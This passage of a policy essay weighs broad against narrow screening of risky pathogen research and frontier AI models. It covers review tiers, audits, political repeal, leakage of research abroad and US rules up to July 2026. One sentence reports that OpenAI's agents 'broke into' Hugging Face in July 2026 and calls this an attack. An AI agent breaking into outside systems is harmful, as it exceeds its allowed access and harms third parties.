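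Vague definitions make this worse, because scientists cannot easily rule out that an official will disagree with them later. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) quotes a news report saying that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear the wording could complicate the rules instead of clarifying them. The policy offers some protection because it excludes dangerous outcomes that experts consider possible but highly unlikely. Even so, if one in twenty scientists whose projects the wide screen would have cleared flags the project to be safe, the pile in the example grows from 509 files to about 980, and the extra files contain at most one hazard.

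Scientists can also avoid both the paperwork and the risk of punishment by choosing another topic. That is good if they give up an experiment that might start a pandemic, but a loss if they give up studying how tuberculosis survives antibiotics. Neither case would appear in any count of flagged projects.

Once a project is under way, scientists have an incentive to flag less. A scientist who realises that funded work might meet the definition should halt it, analyse the risks and inform the agency. If the work may be dangerous gain-of-function research, the scientist must stop immediately and report within 24 hours. A flag at this stage stops the scientist's own experiment, perhaps with staff and animals waiting, so the scientist is tempted to dismiss an odd result. The policy may therefore produce too many flags before work begins and too few after a surprising result, when they would be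 most useful.

All of this is a prediction from incentives, because the policy is too new to have a track record. The likely excess of flags would shrink if agencies punished only deliberate falsehoods and promised not to punish scientists who had followed published guidance in good faith. Penalizing unnecessary flags would be a poor remedy because it would give scientists a reason not to report doubtful cases.

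### Keeping the dangerous files apart

A funder can use the wide trigger without mixing all the files together. Suppose the 57 files that the narrow trigger picks out go to a full review, where reviewers still recognise 90% of the hazards. The other 452 files, which contain two more hazards, go to different reviewers, who read them quickly and send anything suspicious to the full review. If the quick readers recognise one of the two hazards and the full review confirms it, the total is 7.3 hazards found, compared with 6.3 for the narrow screen and 5.4 when all the files are reviewed together.

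The tiered screen also costs less than full reviews of all 509 files, about $2 million compared with about $10 million, at $20,000 per full review and $2,000 per quick reading. As long as the quick readings do not take time or money from the full reviews, the tiered screen catches at least as many hazards as the narrow one.

The weakness of a tiered system is its lower tier. Only about one in 226 files there is a hazard, so the quick readers should be the most likely to miss hazards because of their rarity, and they also have the least time. A scientist who learns which words send a proposal to full review may also avoid those words.

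In another version, reviewers read every flagged file quickly and pass on only the doubtful ones. This is riskier, because a hazard has to get through both stages for anyone to act on it. If second-stage reviewers recognise 90% of the hazards they receive, the first stage must pass on more than seven of the nine hazards (78%) to beat the narrow screen, and hurried reviewers could easily fail to do that.

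NIH is considering tiers for its biosafety rules. At present, a full institutional committee must handle all of its assigned reviews. NIH (2026) proposes letting one member, or a few, approve certain classes of work, such as research with well-characterised cell lines or with unmodified microbes from Risk Group 2, which rarely cause serious disease in people. The draft would also extend the rules from engineered genetic material to biohazards in general. NIH describes the changes as widening the scope while "removing red tape for low-risk research". The combination is sensible, provided that someone checks whether scientists have put their projects in the right classes.

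Screening later can also reduce the number of files to review. NTI's *guidance for assessing biosecurity and biosafety risks* advises funders to examine risks only after they have judged scientific merit, and only for shortlisted proposals. If a funder shortlists one proposal in five, the wide screen produces about 102 files instead of 509. The 2026 policy partly follows this approach by delaying only the full assessment until an agency is considering funding the project. However, another funder that does not screen at all may support a rejected proposal. Reviewers may also find it harder to say no once colleagues have called the project excellent.

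### Exemptions and shared standards

A funder can exempt some work from review because it is so well understood. The 2024 framework for DNA synthesis, which the November policy replaced, flagged sequences that best matched a regulated pathogen or toxin. But it exempted any sequence identical to one found in an unregulated organism, as the Center for Health Security explains. Related microbes share many genes, so without this exemption suppliers would have had to investigate customers who wanted DNA that also occurs in a harmless organism.

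In the worked example, an exemption that removed 300 of the 500 harmless files and no hazardous ones would leave 209 to read. But if it also removed one of the nine hazards, reviewers would need to recognise more than 79% of the remaining eight to beat the narrow screen. An exemption is therefore worth having only if very few hazards fit its description. The safest exemptions are defined by the material and the procedure. An exemption for vaccine research is defined by the scientist's purpose, which is why the US advisory board wanted to end it in 2023. Exemptions also go out of date as scientists discover new uses for familiar material, and a dishonest customer can exploit a fixed limit. Esvelt warns that someone could order many fragments shorter than 50 nucleotides from different suppliers and join them.

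Worked examples would help scientists and reviewers apply the same standard to cases that are not clearly safe. RAND's working paper *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that federal agencies adopt objective criteria that both experts and AI systems could use in reviews. A shared rubric should reduce disagreements like those in the Godbold study. It might also counter the effect of rarity, since reviewers who must answer the same specific questions about every file are less free to raise their standard of proof without noticing. The search experiments did not test this possibility.

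But reviewers can agree and still be wrong. Three reviewers who use the same faulty rubric will all miss the same hazard, while one of three who think differently might catch it. An AI system that reads every file would have the same problem on a larger scale, because one blind spot would affect every decision.

Publishing the criteria also helps people who want to evade them, so the funder Sentinel Bio wants DNA suppliers to keep some of their practices uncertain. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) lists this "strategic ambiguity" among the goals for 2030, along with cheap and easy access for legitimate customers. Reviewers of public grants probably need a different approach. A DNA supplier has to worry about customers who lie, but most scientists who apply for public grants are trying to follow the rules, and secrecy would mainly confuse them.

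### What deadlines can and cannot do

The 2026 policy normally limits reviews to 90 days, but agencies can request an expedited review of no more than 30 days for research that responds to a declared emergency or is critical to national security. A deadline directly lowers F because it limits how long a harmless project can be delayed.

The policy does not add any reviewers. If files arrive evenly through the year and each takes the full 90 days, about 14 would be open at any time under the narrow screen and about 125 under the wide one. A board with enough staff for 14 would have to rush the larger load or miss the deadline. The policy allows it to miss the deadline by adding "to the extent practicable", but does not specify what happens to an overdue file. An overloaded board would let more hazards through if agencies treated silence as approval, and would hold up more harmless work if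 they refused to fund anything without an answer.

Agency heads who request the expedited route must find that the potential benefits exceed the potential risks, which is much of what the review is supposed to establish. In a real emergency a provisional judgment may be the best anyone can do, but reviewers who have 30 days and know that an agency head has already reached that conclusion may not look very hard for reasons to disagree.

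### Finding out what the screen missed

None of these remedies measures how many hazards never reach the reviewers. A funder can find out directly by examining a random sample of unflagged projects. The 2026 policy permits such checks by allowing the board to audit up to 25% of negative attestations each year, but it does not require any audits.

In the worked example, the wide screen leaves 9,491 projects unflagged. The table shows what an audit could establish if it found no hazards in the files it examined, assuming auditors recognise every hazard they read. The last two columns give the worst case that would still have at least a 5% chance of producing that result.

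| Share audited | Files to read | Most missed hazards consistent with a clean audit | Lowest sensitivity consistent with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 298 | 3% |
| 5% | 475 | 58 | 13% |
| 25% | 2,373 | 10 | 47% |

After one clean year, even with the largest audit permitted, the screen might be catching anywhere from fewer than half of the hazards to all of them. Four clean years in a row would raise the lowest plausible sensitivity to 78%, because the limit of ten missed hazards would then apply to all four years together. Auditors could also learn more from the same effort by sampling virology projects heavily and fields such as plant ecology lightly, as long as they still read a few files from every field.

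A 25% audit means reading 2,373 files, more than four times as many as the wide screen flags, and the same board has to do both jobs. Without separate staff for them, audits could cause the overload they are supposed to detect. Audits also make mistaken attestations more likely to come to light, which gives nervous scientists another reason to flag everything. Officials could avoid this by using audits to measure the screen and punishing only deliberate falsehoods.

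DNA suppliers can measure sensitivity more quickly through red-teaming, in which testers pose as attackers. Under the November policy, NIST will test screening software and suppliers this way. Monrad and colleagues want 90% of suppliers to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic red-team tests by 2030. Because the testers know which orders are dangerous, they learn something from every order. If a screen caught 45 of 50 dangerous orders, its sensitivity to orders of that kind would probably be between 78% and 97%, a far more precise estimate than a clean audit of 2,373 files could give.

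A funder could likewise slip invented hazardous proposals into the reviewers' pile and tell them afterwards which ones they missed. This would measure how often reviewers recognize a hazard, which the whole capacity problem depends on, and it resembles the one change that helped people find rare targets in the search experiments. It might also increase false alarms, but that is acceptable when a miss is hundreds of times worse than a false alarm. But invented proposals only test for dangers that somebody has already thought of, and they cannot show whether real scientists attest correctly. Sam Weiss Evans argued in Issues in Science and Technology that new security concerns are most likely to arise in the fields that get the least security attention, which only a random audit would cover.

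### Tiers for AI models

A regulator of frontier AI has far fewer files to review and can test the finished product. It can therefore use compute as the first filter, as Heim and Koessler proposed, then run capability tests and fully review only the models that do worryingly well on them.

Suppose the threshold flags 20 models, a short set of tests costs $150,000 and a full review costs $1.5 million. These figures are again illustrative, though the cost of a full review is close to The Future Society's estimate for a 10²⁶ model. Reviewing all 20 in full costs $30 million. Testing them all and fully reviewing the five most worrying costs $10.5 million. With M at $50 million and one hazardous model among the 20, both are worthwhile, but the net benefit is $39.5 million for the tiered version and $20 million for the full reviews. If the chance that any of the models is hazardous is only one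 in ten, the expected benefit is $5 million, and the tiered version is worthwhile only if the short tests send no more than one model to a full review.

The weak point is the short test, which may not show what a model can do, especially if later training or better tools improve it. A developer that wants to avoid the full review also has no reason to help the testers. Regulators should therefore set the pass mark so that doubtful models go on to the full review, and retest models after major changes.

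A right to rebut, like the one in the EU, lets a developer show that a large model is harmless. It puts the work on the party that knows the model best, and it could free developers of video generators and outdated models from most of their duties. But developers will submit only the evidence that helps them, and somebody has to check it. That is manageable with 20 models. If a fixed threshold came to cover hundreds and most developers objected, the rebuttals would themselves create a backlog. The regulator could reduce it by ruling on whole classes of models, for example by clearing every model that is no more capable than one it has already cleared.

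The tests and rebuttals don't cover models below the threshold, so AI regulators also need audits. They could test a random sample of smaller models each year, starting with those whose developers have published the weights. Testers can download these models without permission. Early warnings about them are also especially valuable because nobody can recall the copies.

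## Does overreach weaken oversight politically?

A screen that sorts projects well is no use if politicians repeal it. Critics who object to broad rules on political grounds expect such rules to burden many people whose work poses no catastrophic hazard. Those people would organise through professional societies or trade associations, and politicians would repeal or narrow the rule. Some people would find ways around it in the meantime. Hazardous projects would then go ahead unexamined, including some that a narrower rule would have caught.

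The strength of this objection depends on what would replace the wide screen if politicians repealed it. In the worked example, the wide screen flags nine hazards and the narrow one flags seven. Suppose the narrow screen is certain to last. If nothing would replace the wide screen, it is the worse choice once the chance of repeal exceeds 22%. If a weak rule that flags four hazards would replace it, the threshold is 40%. If the narrow screen would replace it, choosing the wide screen never results in fewer flagged hazards, and the funder's only losses are from the extra false positives and perhaps some goodwill.

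Anger among scientists is therefore not enough to confirm the objection. Good evidence would show that people with harmless projects got a rule changed, and that the new rule caught fewer hazards than a modest one would have caught from the start. Opponents' reactions when officials narrow a rule are also useful evidence, because those who then accept it were probably objecting to its breadth, while those who keep fighting might have opposed any rule.

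### Virologists and the 2023 proposal

On 27 January 2023 the US biosecurity advisory board (NSABB) approved 13 recommendations. One would have extended dual-use review from fifteen listed agents to every human, animal and plant pathogen. The day before, 156 virologists had published an appeal for calm, *Virology under the Microscope* (Goodrum, Lowen and colleagues, 2023). They warned against changing policy rashly and argued that Congress should not legislate on such technical decisions. But they accepted that the risks of some experiments clearly outweigh the benefits, and that there should be mechanisms to prevent those experiments.

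Seven scientists who had signed the appeal then answered the recommendations one by one in *Oversight of Pathogen Research Must Be Carefully Calibrated and Clearly Defined*. Their main complaint was about scope. For example, some pathogens lose virulence in the laboratory, so scientists routinely pass them through animals to maintain it, and the proposal might have required federal review of this work. They also objected to ending the exemptions for surveillance and vaccine research.

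Yet they are unlikely to have opposed all regulation, because they agreed outright with five of the 13 recommendations, including two that would have widened oversight. One would have removed the words "directly misapplied" from the definition of dual-use research of concern, and the other would have applied the rules to research regardless of who funded it.

The White House asked for public comments that September, and the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) welcomed the request (Science, 2023). *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (Science, 2024) described the final policy, released in May 2024, as narrower than the earlier proposal, which many scientists had feared would complicate work on cold viruses and herpesviruses. The dual-use rules now covered a list of more than 100 agents instead of every pathogen. Allen Segal of ASM said the policy "strikes a good balance",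 and Tom Inglesby, who had wanted tighter rules, called it "a very big step forward".

So scientists' opposition probably changed a rule, and ASM accepted the rule once it had changed. The scientists did not get everything they wanted. Epstein notes that the White House still ended the exemptions. It also set one threshold lower than the board had proposed, by covering enhanced pathogens that pose a "significant" rather than a "severe" threat to public health.

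The narrowing probably let few pandemic hazards through. The stricter of the policy's two categories still applied to any experiment that might create a pandemic pathogen, whatever pathogen it started with. A project to make a cold virus deadly and highly contagious would have gone to review, while most studies of ordinary colds would not. In this case the opposition mainly removed false positives, and the policy was still broader than those it replaced.

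### Repeal from the other side

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. One day earlier, the White House issued an executive order that gave its science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy, as the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) recounts. The replacement did not come until July 2026. The people who ended the policy thought it was too weak, and in the order President Trump accused the previous administration of allowing dangerous research with too little oversight.

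Universities had already spent heavily to prepare for it. Gillum (2025), in *A possible turning point for research governance in the life sciences*, reports that some had rewritten their protocols and converted laboratories to high containment. The order stopped these preparations. It did not explicitly repeal the 2014 and 2017 policies, so nobody could be sure which still applied. Some screening may therefore have weakened for a time. Universities that prepared early also have a reason to wait next time, since the next policy may not last either.

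Kupferschmidt (2025), in *Trump moves to tighten rules on risky research*, reported that some experts thought the order's definition of risky research too broad, while others saw an improvement. The next day, ASM's *Pausing Research Not a Path to Better Biosafety & Biosecurity* (2025) urged the administration to work with scientists on guidance. ASM took a sharper tone after NIH suspended dozens of grants, many for tuberculosis research. In a letter to NIH's director on behalf of 40 organisations, ASM (2025) called the scope of the agencies' actions "far broader than intended". It asked for evidence-based policy and more money for laboratory safety, but not for repeal of the order.

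The permanent policy of July 2026 was even broader. ASM (2026) replied that it supported robust oversight but found the definitions broad, the penalties high and the line between the two tiers ambiguous. The lower tier, which lets agencies fund borderline work after review, may have been a concession to scientists, but there is no direct evidence of this. Agencies could also narrow the policy in the guidance they must issue by November.

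Broad burdens may not reliably produce effective opposition. This policy requires everyone who applies for federal life-science funding to sign a statement, so it affects far more harmless projects than earlier rules did, yet protest has so far changed it less than it changed the 2023 proposal. The policy is only ten weeks old, so that could change, but scientists' influence may depend more on whether the government wants their approval than on how many of them a rule annoys.

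The critics also want different things. Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter controls, told Science that officials could apply the policy in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ. Clearer definitions might well satisfy him. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks the government intended to "put a chill on all kinds of research" into infectious diseases. Scientists who share her view would probably distrust even a better-drafted version.

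Outright opposition to new oversight is harder to find. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) quotes Brenna Doran, an infection-control consultant, who wants to know what gap another oversight committee would fill before one is created. She is asking for evidence, but that demand could become a reason to reject every proposal. At a 2023 workshop for supporters and opponents of the riskiest experiments, one participant thought everyone agreed on more than 90% of the issues. Casadevall, Imperiale and colleagues (2023), in *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern*, attribute the remaining disagreement to how people weigh uncertain risks against benefits nobody can foresee.

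ASM also welcomed NIH's separate plan to modernise its biosafety rules. NIH held six regional listening sessions before writing the draft, which covers more kinds of work but reduces paperwork for low-risk research. If scientists still support the final version, that would be evidence that a wide trigger can keep their support when most flagged research faces only light requirements.

The select agent rules have lasted more than twenty years even though they have hindered harmless work, and nearly all the investigators who answered one survey supported regulating these agents. The survey would have missed scientists who had left the field because of the rules, so support among everyone affected may be lower.

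### What opponents of AI laws won

California's SB 1047 is the best-known case in AI. The bill would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. Developers would have had to hire outside auditors every year, maintain the ability to shut such a model down, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did many start-up founders and academics. The founders' and academics' opposition fits the political objection only loosely, because few of them would ever have trained a model large enough to be covered.

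Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 for reasons that concern both kinds of error. He wrote that it could give the public a "false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models, since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied stringent standards even to a large system's basic functions. He rejected the view that California should wait for a catastrophe before acting. It is unclear from these stated reasons how much the companies' lobbying mattered.

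A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by state senator Scott Wiener. It keeps the 10²⁶ threshold and drops the $100 million condition, so its trigger is, if anything, wider than the earlier bill's, although it is usually called the narrower law. Its duties are much lighter. Newsom's first complaint, about smaller models, applies equally to SB 53. This suggests that the burden on developers of flagged models mattered more to the outcome than the number of models flagged.

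| Rule | What changed after opposition | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| California: SB 1047, then SB 53 | No shutdown requirement, yearly outside audit or ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | The 10²⁶ threshold, published safety plans and incident reports |
| New York: RAISE Act | Maximum fines fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and the clause on distilled models disappeared | The 10²⁶ threshold and incident reports |
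| EU AI Act | Duties for "high-risk" uses moved to December 2027 and August 2028 | Duties for the largest general-purpose models |

New York is the clearest example of a change that could cause a miss. Under the original definition, the state could have flagged a cheaper model distilled from a frontier model, and now it may not. But the companies with the most to gain from the change were frontier developers, whose projects the screen is supposed to examine. The political objection is about people with harmless projects, who seem to have played a smaller part.

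The EU's delay is weaker evidence about catastrophic hazards. The delayed high-risk duties concern uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and the technical standards companies needed to comply were late. In July 2025 a group of European chief executives asked for a two-year pause that would also cover general-purpose models. They got a delay for the high-risk duties, but the duties for the largest models began on time.

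Some politicians tried to remove state rules altogether. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Supporters of both measures complained that companies faced different laws in different states. Because the moratorium would have blocked narrow and broad laws alike, California could not have escaped it by drafting SB 53 more carefully.

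The only screen in this history that disappeared without a comparable replacement was the federal reporting requirement for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Developers had to provide little more than information, and the requirement may never have flagged a model, so false positives cannot explain its repeal. However, it was one small part of a long executive order that also covered discrimination, immigration and the government's own use of AI. Even a narrow screen that puts little burden on developers can disappear when politicians repeal the larger policy that contains it.

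### How a narrow screen can lose public trust

Opposition can also come from people who think a screen is too weak. If reviewers examine very few projects and rarely explain their decisions, the public has little reason to trust them. When an alarming project that nobody reviewed comes to light, people may conclude that the screen failed, whether or not the project was hazardous. Politicians may then rush to write a much stricter rule.

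In pathogen research, the P3CO framework led to four reviews in seven years, and NIH decided that the Wuhan grant did not need one. Godbold and colleagues recall that the government faced public scrutiny over how it applied the framework, and that outside experts wanted it to draw clear lines and apply them transparently. In December 2022, Congress told the White House to review the policy and include measures for greater transparency. According to Epstein, this was the first US statute to mention enhanced pathogens of pandemic potential.

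Pressure continued after the 2024 policy. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that some researchers wanted an independent agency to decide on risky experiments. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* describes investigations of research oversight by both houses of Congress and a Senate committee hearing that July on the Risky Research Review Act. The bill would create a board to review federal funding for high-risk research. Senator Rand Paul, who had clashed with Anthony Fauci over the Wuhan grant, sponsored it.

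The ban on dangerous gain-of-function research followed. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (Bhattacharya, 2026), NIH's director presented it as fulfilling the promise of "strong and transparent oversight" he had made to the public at his confirmation hearing. The government is also considering whether to regulate privately funded work. Campaigners who had distrusted the old system were pleased. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson (2026) even welcomed the case-by-case review of borderline projects, because no list can anticipate everything scientists might try.

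Goodrum and colleagues had anticipated some of this, fearing that congressional hearings would spread distrust of science and end in legislated restrictions. But they blamed a small, vocal group of critics and assured readers that the rare experiments of concern already faced "stringent oversight". With so few reviews as evidence, that assurance was unlikely to persuade anyone who doubted it. Officials can also damage trust in smaller ways. When the White House dropped the rule that an enhanced pathogen must be a credible source of a future pandemic, Epstein worried that people would suspect the rule had impeded experiments that some agency wanted to do.

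COVID-19 complicates this explanation. The pandemic killed millions of people and began in a city with a leading coronavirus laboratory, so politicians would have demanded tighter rules under almost any screening system. If the P3CO reviewers had examined the Wuhan grant and published their reasons, officials might have faced less suspicion, but probably not much less.

AI offers a second, very recent test. Oversight of frontier developers was light when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In September, Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation, and Reuters reported that OpenAI was calling for mandatory national safety rules. A national law might also spare the company from several state laws, so its call is not purely a response to the incidents. But the accord that Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September was voluntary and had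 no legal force. Illinois passed a stricter law than California's, but its governor signed it five days before the attack began. So far, the incidents have increased demand for regulation but have not produced a binding law in the United States.

### Which direction has more support

The history of pathogen policy fits the second mechanism somewhat better. Each new US policy since 2017 has been broader than the one before, and critics who thought oversight too weak ended the 2024 policy. Scientists narrowed one proposal, but the result was still broader than the existing rules. This evidence is weak because the changes since 2020 all followed the same pandemic and so amount to little more than one observation.

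The record on AI regulation gives the political objection more support. Opponents defeated one bill and weakened another, and at least one of the changes could let a hazardous model through. But large developers did much of the lobbying, and they mostly won lighter duties rather than a higher threshold. This supports keeping the duties on flagged models light more than it supports flagging fewer models.

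None of these cases comes close to showing a 22% chance that widening a trigger will lead to its abolition. They also don't show that the chance is lower, since there are only a handful of rules and nobody knows how many hazards any of them missed. The policy of July 2026 may become a better test. If protests force agencies to narrow it so far that they review fewer pandemic experiments than they would have under the 2024 policy, it will be the first clear case supporting the political objection.

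## Does strict screening move dangerous research abroad?

A strict screen that survives political opposition can still fail if the research it stops continues elsewhere, because escaped viruses and computer attacks can cross borders. The screen could even make a catastrophe more likely if the work moves somewhere with weaker rules.

### How much leakage cancels the benefit

Let L be the leakage, the share of restricted research that continues elsewhere, and suppose that hazardous work is k times as risky in its new location as it was at home. If a country stops all its hazardous projects, it removes all their risk at home, but L × k times that risk reappears elsewhere. Total risk falls only if

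L < 1/k

If projects are three times as risky abroad, a country that blocks them does more good than harm as long as fewer than a third continue there.

Most reviews make a project safer instead of stopping it. Suppose review halves the risk of every project that stays. Those projects then carry (1 − L)/2 of the original risk, and the ones that leave carry L × k, so total risk falls only if

L < 1/(2k − 1)

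When k is 3, the limit is one fifth rather than a third. Review removes only half the risk from each project that stays, so it takes fewer departures to cancel the benefit.

| Risk in the new location compared with home | Leakage must be below this if the country stops the work | Leakage must be below this if review halves the risk |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 times | 67% | 50% |
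| 3 times | 33% | 20% |
| 10 times | 10% | about 5% |

A scientist whose project is refused has much more reason to move abroad than one who has to wait 90 days for a review, so the table does not show that refusing projects is safer than reviewing them.

Leakage below the limit still lowers M. In the worked example, review halved an expected loss of $100 million, so M was $50 million. If 10% of hazardous projects move to places where they are three times as risky, total risk falls by only a quarter, and M drops to $25 million. The wide screen is then worth using only if each flag costs less than about $110,000, down from $220,000.

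Harmless projects can leave too. The wide screen flags about 500 of them and nine hazardous ones. If one in ten of each group goes abroad, the country loses about 50 harmless projects and, on average, about one hazardous one. Losing the 50 reduces the country's scientific output without changing the hazard. The world loses less, since most of that research still gets done. A count of departing scientists would therefore mostly measure the science the country has lost rather than the hazardous research that has moved abroad.

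### Where pathogen research could go

Scientists in many countries already do this kind of work. *Understanding the Global Gain-of-Function Research Landscape* (Schuerger, Batalis and colleagues, 2023) identified about 7,000 papers from 2000 to mid-2022 in which researchers had added or removed pathogen functions. About half of them, roughly 3,500, had no contributors from US institutions. Most of these are no cause for alarm, since experiments that weaken a pathogen were more common than those that strengthen one.

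Nearly all the research that Schuerger and colleagues found involved pathogens that need only biosafety level 2 or 3. People who doubt that leakage is a serious problem often reply that high-security laboratories and their staff are hard to move, but that is true of level 4, the highest containment level. About a fifth of the papers used serial passage, which requires no gene-editing technology. Scientists infect one group of cells or animals after another and let the pathogen evolve. The pathogens are not always hard to get either. Morse notes that someone with some training in microbiology could isolate many of the select agents from nature.

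The risk of the work in its new location is harder to establish. According to King's College London's *Boom in labs handling dangerous pathogens* (2023), the number of level 4 laboratories in operation, under construction or planned rose from 59 in 23 countries to 69 in 27 within two years. Many of the Asian countries gaining such laboratories score poorly on managing biological risks. King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* found that only one of the 27 countries had comprehensive national legislation on dual-use research. That country is Canada, whose law also covers experiments without government funding, according to the news site MedicalBrief. King's College London's *Fifty-nine labs around world handle the deadliest pathogens* reports that Germany, Switzerland and the UK have some oversight, for instance from funders that require grant holders to check their work for dual-use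 risks.

Governments wanted the new laboratories after COVID-19 to prepare for future pandemics and might have built them whatever the United States did, so the laboratories are not evidence that strict screening moves research abroad. The lack of a dual-use law also does not prove that a country's laboratories are dangerous. Germany, as Morse recounts, passed no new biosecurity law after the anthrax letters of 2001, but since 1900 it has required scientists who work with dangerous pathogens to have suitable training and a state licence. Its laboratories might be just as safe as American ones.

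Written rules are also weak evidence of what happens in practice. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, compared the oversight documents of G20 members with ten key parts of the US system, but did not assess how well those members enforced their rules. Publications are an incomplete guide too. CSET's *Mapping Biosafety Level 3 Laboratories by Publications* points out that many level 3 laboratories diagnose diseases and are less likely to publish. Any value of k for a whole country is therefore close to a guess.

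The 2014 funding pause provides little evidence about leakage, although Europe had no equivalent pause and a scientist with European money could carry on. Nobody appears to have checked whether the eleven or so projects that remained on hold in the United States led to similar experiments abroad, and eleven projects would be too few for a reliable estimate anyway. The pause also applied to American money spent in foreign laboratories, and Fouchier's team in Rotterdam, for example, had worked under an NIH grant.

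The select agent rules provide a little more evidence. Morse reports that more than one prominent scientist publicly gave up research on these agents instead of meeting the new requirements. These cases are not leakage, because the scientists quit the work rather than moving it abroad. In interviews, researchers also complained that the rules had slowed shipments of organisms to foreign partners, which would have made it harder to shift experiments abroad through a collaboration.

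Permitting an experiment can also spread risky work. Selgelid describes a worry that as more gain-of-function studies appear, others will do similar work in countries or institutions with weaker infrastructure or oversight. If publishing a method leads others to copy it, a country that refuses the first experiment might reduce the number of foreign copies. The leakage formula omits this effect, so it may make strict screening look worse than it is.

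The Dutch government tried to control publication directly. In 2012 it treated the methods in Fouchier's H5N1 paper as sensitive technology and made him obtain an export licence before he sent the paper to Science. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, and an appeals court avoided the main question two years later. *What next for gain-of-function research in Europe?* (Fears and ter Meulen, 2015) reports that a working group of European science academies considered export control an "inappropriate and ineffective vehicle" for blocking submissions to journals outside Europe. It might be ineffective because a journal inside the EU could publish the same paper for the world to read. The working group wanted researchers, institutions and funders to consider, from the time someone proposed an experiment, what was safe to publish.

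### What happened to stem cell research

The best measurements of leakage come from research on human embryonic stem cells, which carries no risk of a pandemic. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for this research to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still create and study new lines with private or state money.

In *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), Furman, Murray and Stern counted how often later papers by American and foreign scientists cited 16 early papers on these cells and about 50 on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes that emerged at about the same time and faced no such limit. American research that built on the stem cell papers was 59% below the expected level in 2002 and 2003, and 29% below it from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 the gap was no longer statistically significant.

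Rich universities recovered best, with output from the top 25 in America returning almost to the expected level while other institutions recovered only partly. Harvard set up a stem cell institute in 2004, raised about $50 million from donors within two years and kept the restricted work physically separate from anything federally funded. Papers Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell in 2001 but were unaffected after that, whereas papers by Americans alone fell much further.

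*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan et al., 2015) concluded that the limits had no significant overall effect. Americans contributed to 34% of the field's papers between 1999 and 2010, the same share as for RNA interference. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because scientists published only 42 papers on embryonic stem cells in the five years after the first major study in 1998. A count for the whole period therefore mostly reflects the later years, when American research had largely caught up.

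The funding limits reduced the research they targeted. Vakili and colleagues cite Moon and Cho's finding that Americans did about 6% less work on creating new cell lines than expected from their output in the rest of the field. From 2002 to 2005, countries with permissive rules had a share of this work almost 18% higher than their share of the whole field. Some of the growth abroad may have been deliberate. Interviewees in China, India and Brazil told another researcher that American reluctance had made the field a strategic opportunity for them.

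The shortfall was much larger in countries with stricter laws. Germany, Japan and eight others, most of which made at least some of this research illegal, contributed to 11% of the papers on embryonic stem cells but 25% of those on RNA interference. Permissive countries contributed to 54% of the stem cell papers and 37% of the RNA interference papers. Heavy leakage would raise the permissive countries' share in this way, but so would German scientists giving up the research with nobody replacing them, because the shares have to add up to about 100%.

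Neither study followed individual projects, so neither gives a value for L. They do show that scientists with money and contacts can often get round a funding limit within a few years, in many cases without leaving the country. A pathogen screen might leak less for several reasons. Many virologists accept that some experiments are too dangerous, while most stem cell scientists disagreed with Bush's policy. Donors who will pay for diabetes research may not want to be associated with making influenza more contagious. A law that applied to all research, whoever paid for it, would also close the route that Harvard used. However, serial passage costs less than a new institute, which could make a pathogen screen easier to get round.

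The universities that found other money were among the best equipped. If the same were true of pathogen research, the work that continued would probably be done in good laboratories, and k might be close to 1. Leakage would then make the screen less effective without making the world more dangerous than it was before screening.

### What the 2026 policy can reach

The US government's July 2026 policy is meant to stop American money from paying for risky research abroad. Federal agencies may not fund any life-science research in a "country of concern", or research outside the United States by a listed institution or person. Officials have until 17 November to publish the lists. Before funding other foreign projects that could reasonably threaten health or security, an agency must assess whether the institution's oversight meets American standards. The law firm Butler Snow notes that the policy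 does not yet specify what evidence would be enough, or what happens if an institution falls short.

The ban applies based on the place or the partner, whatever the experiment. A crop genetics study in a listed country loses its federal funding, as does work on bat coronaviruses. Purely computational biology, which the policy otherwise leaves alone, is banned there too. Nearly all the projects this rule stops will be false positives in the sense used here, although the government may have other reasons for stopping them, such as protecting American technology.

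Withdrawing money can also mean giving up influence. When NIH funded coronavirus research in Wuhan, it could require the scientists to stop and report if a virus grew unusually well. A laboratory that loses its American grant and finds another funder no longer has to report to NIH. Suppose half of such laboratories carry on, and their work is twice as risky without American conditions. Total risk would be the same as before, and American officials would know less about it. If fewer than half carried on, withdrawing the money would reduce total risk.

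Within the United States, the policy reaches further than the stem cell rules did. A university that receives any federal money for life sciences must check all its life-science research, including privately funded projects in separate laboratories, and report dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function work to its main federal funder every year. But the policy bans only federal funding for such work. The United States Government acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all such work by American organisations would take new legislation. It only encourages companies and institutes without federal funding to adopt similar procedures, and warns that failing to do so may affect their chances of getting federal money later. A company that never wants a federal grant can ignore that warning. The annual reports may eventually show how much of this research at universities is privately funded.

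### Why AI companies cannot leave as easily

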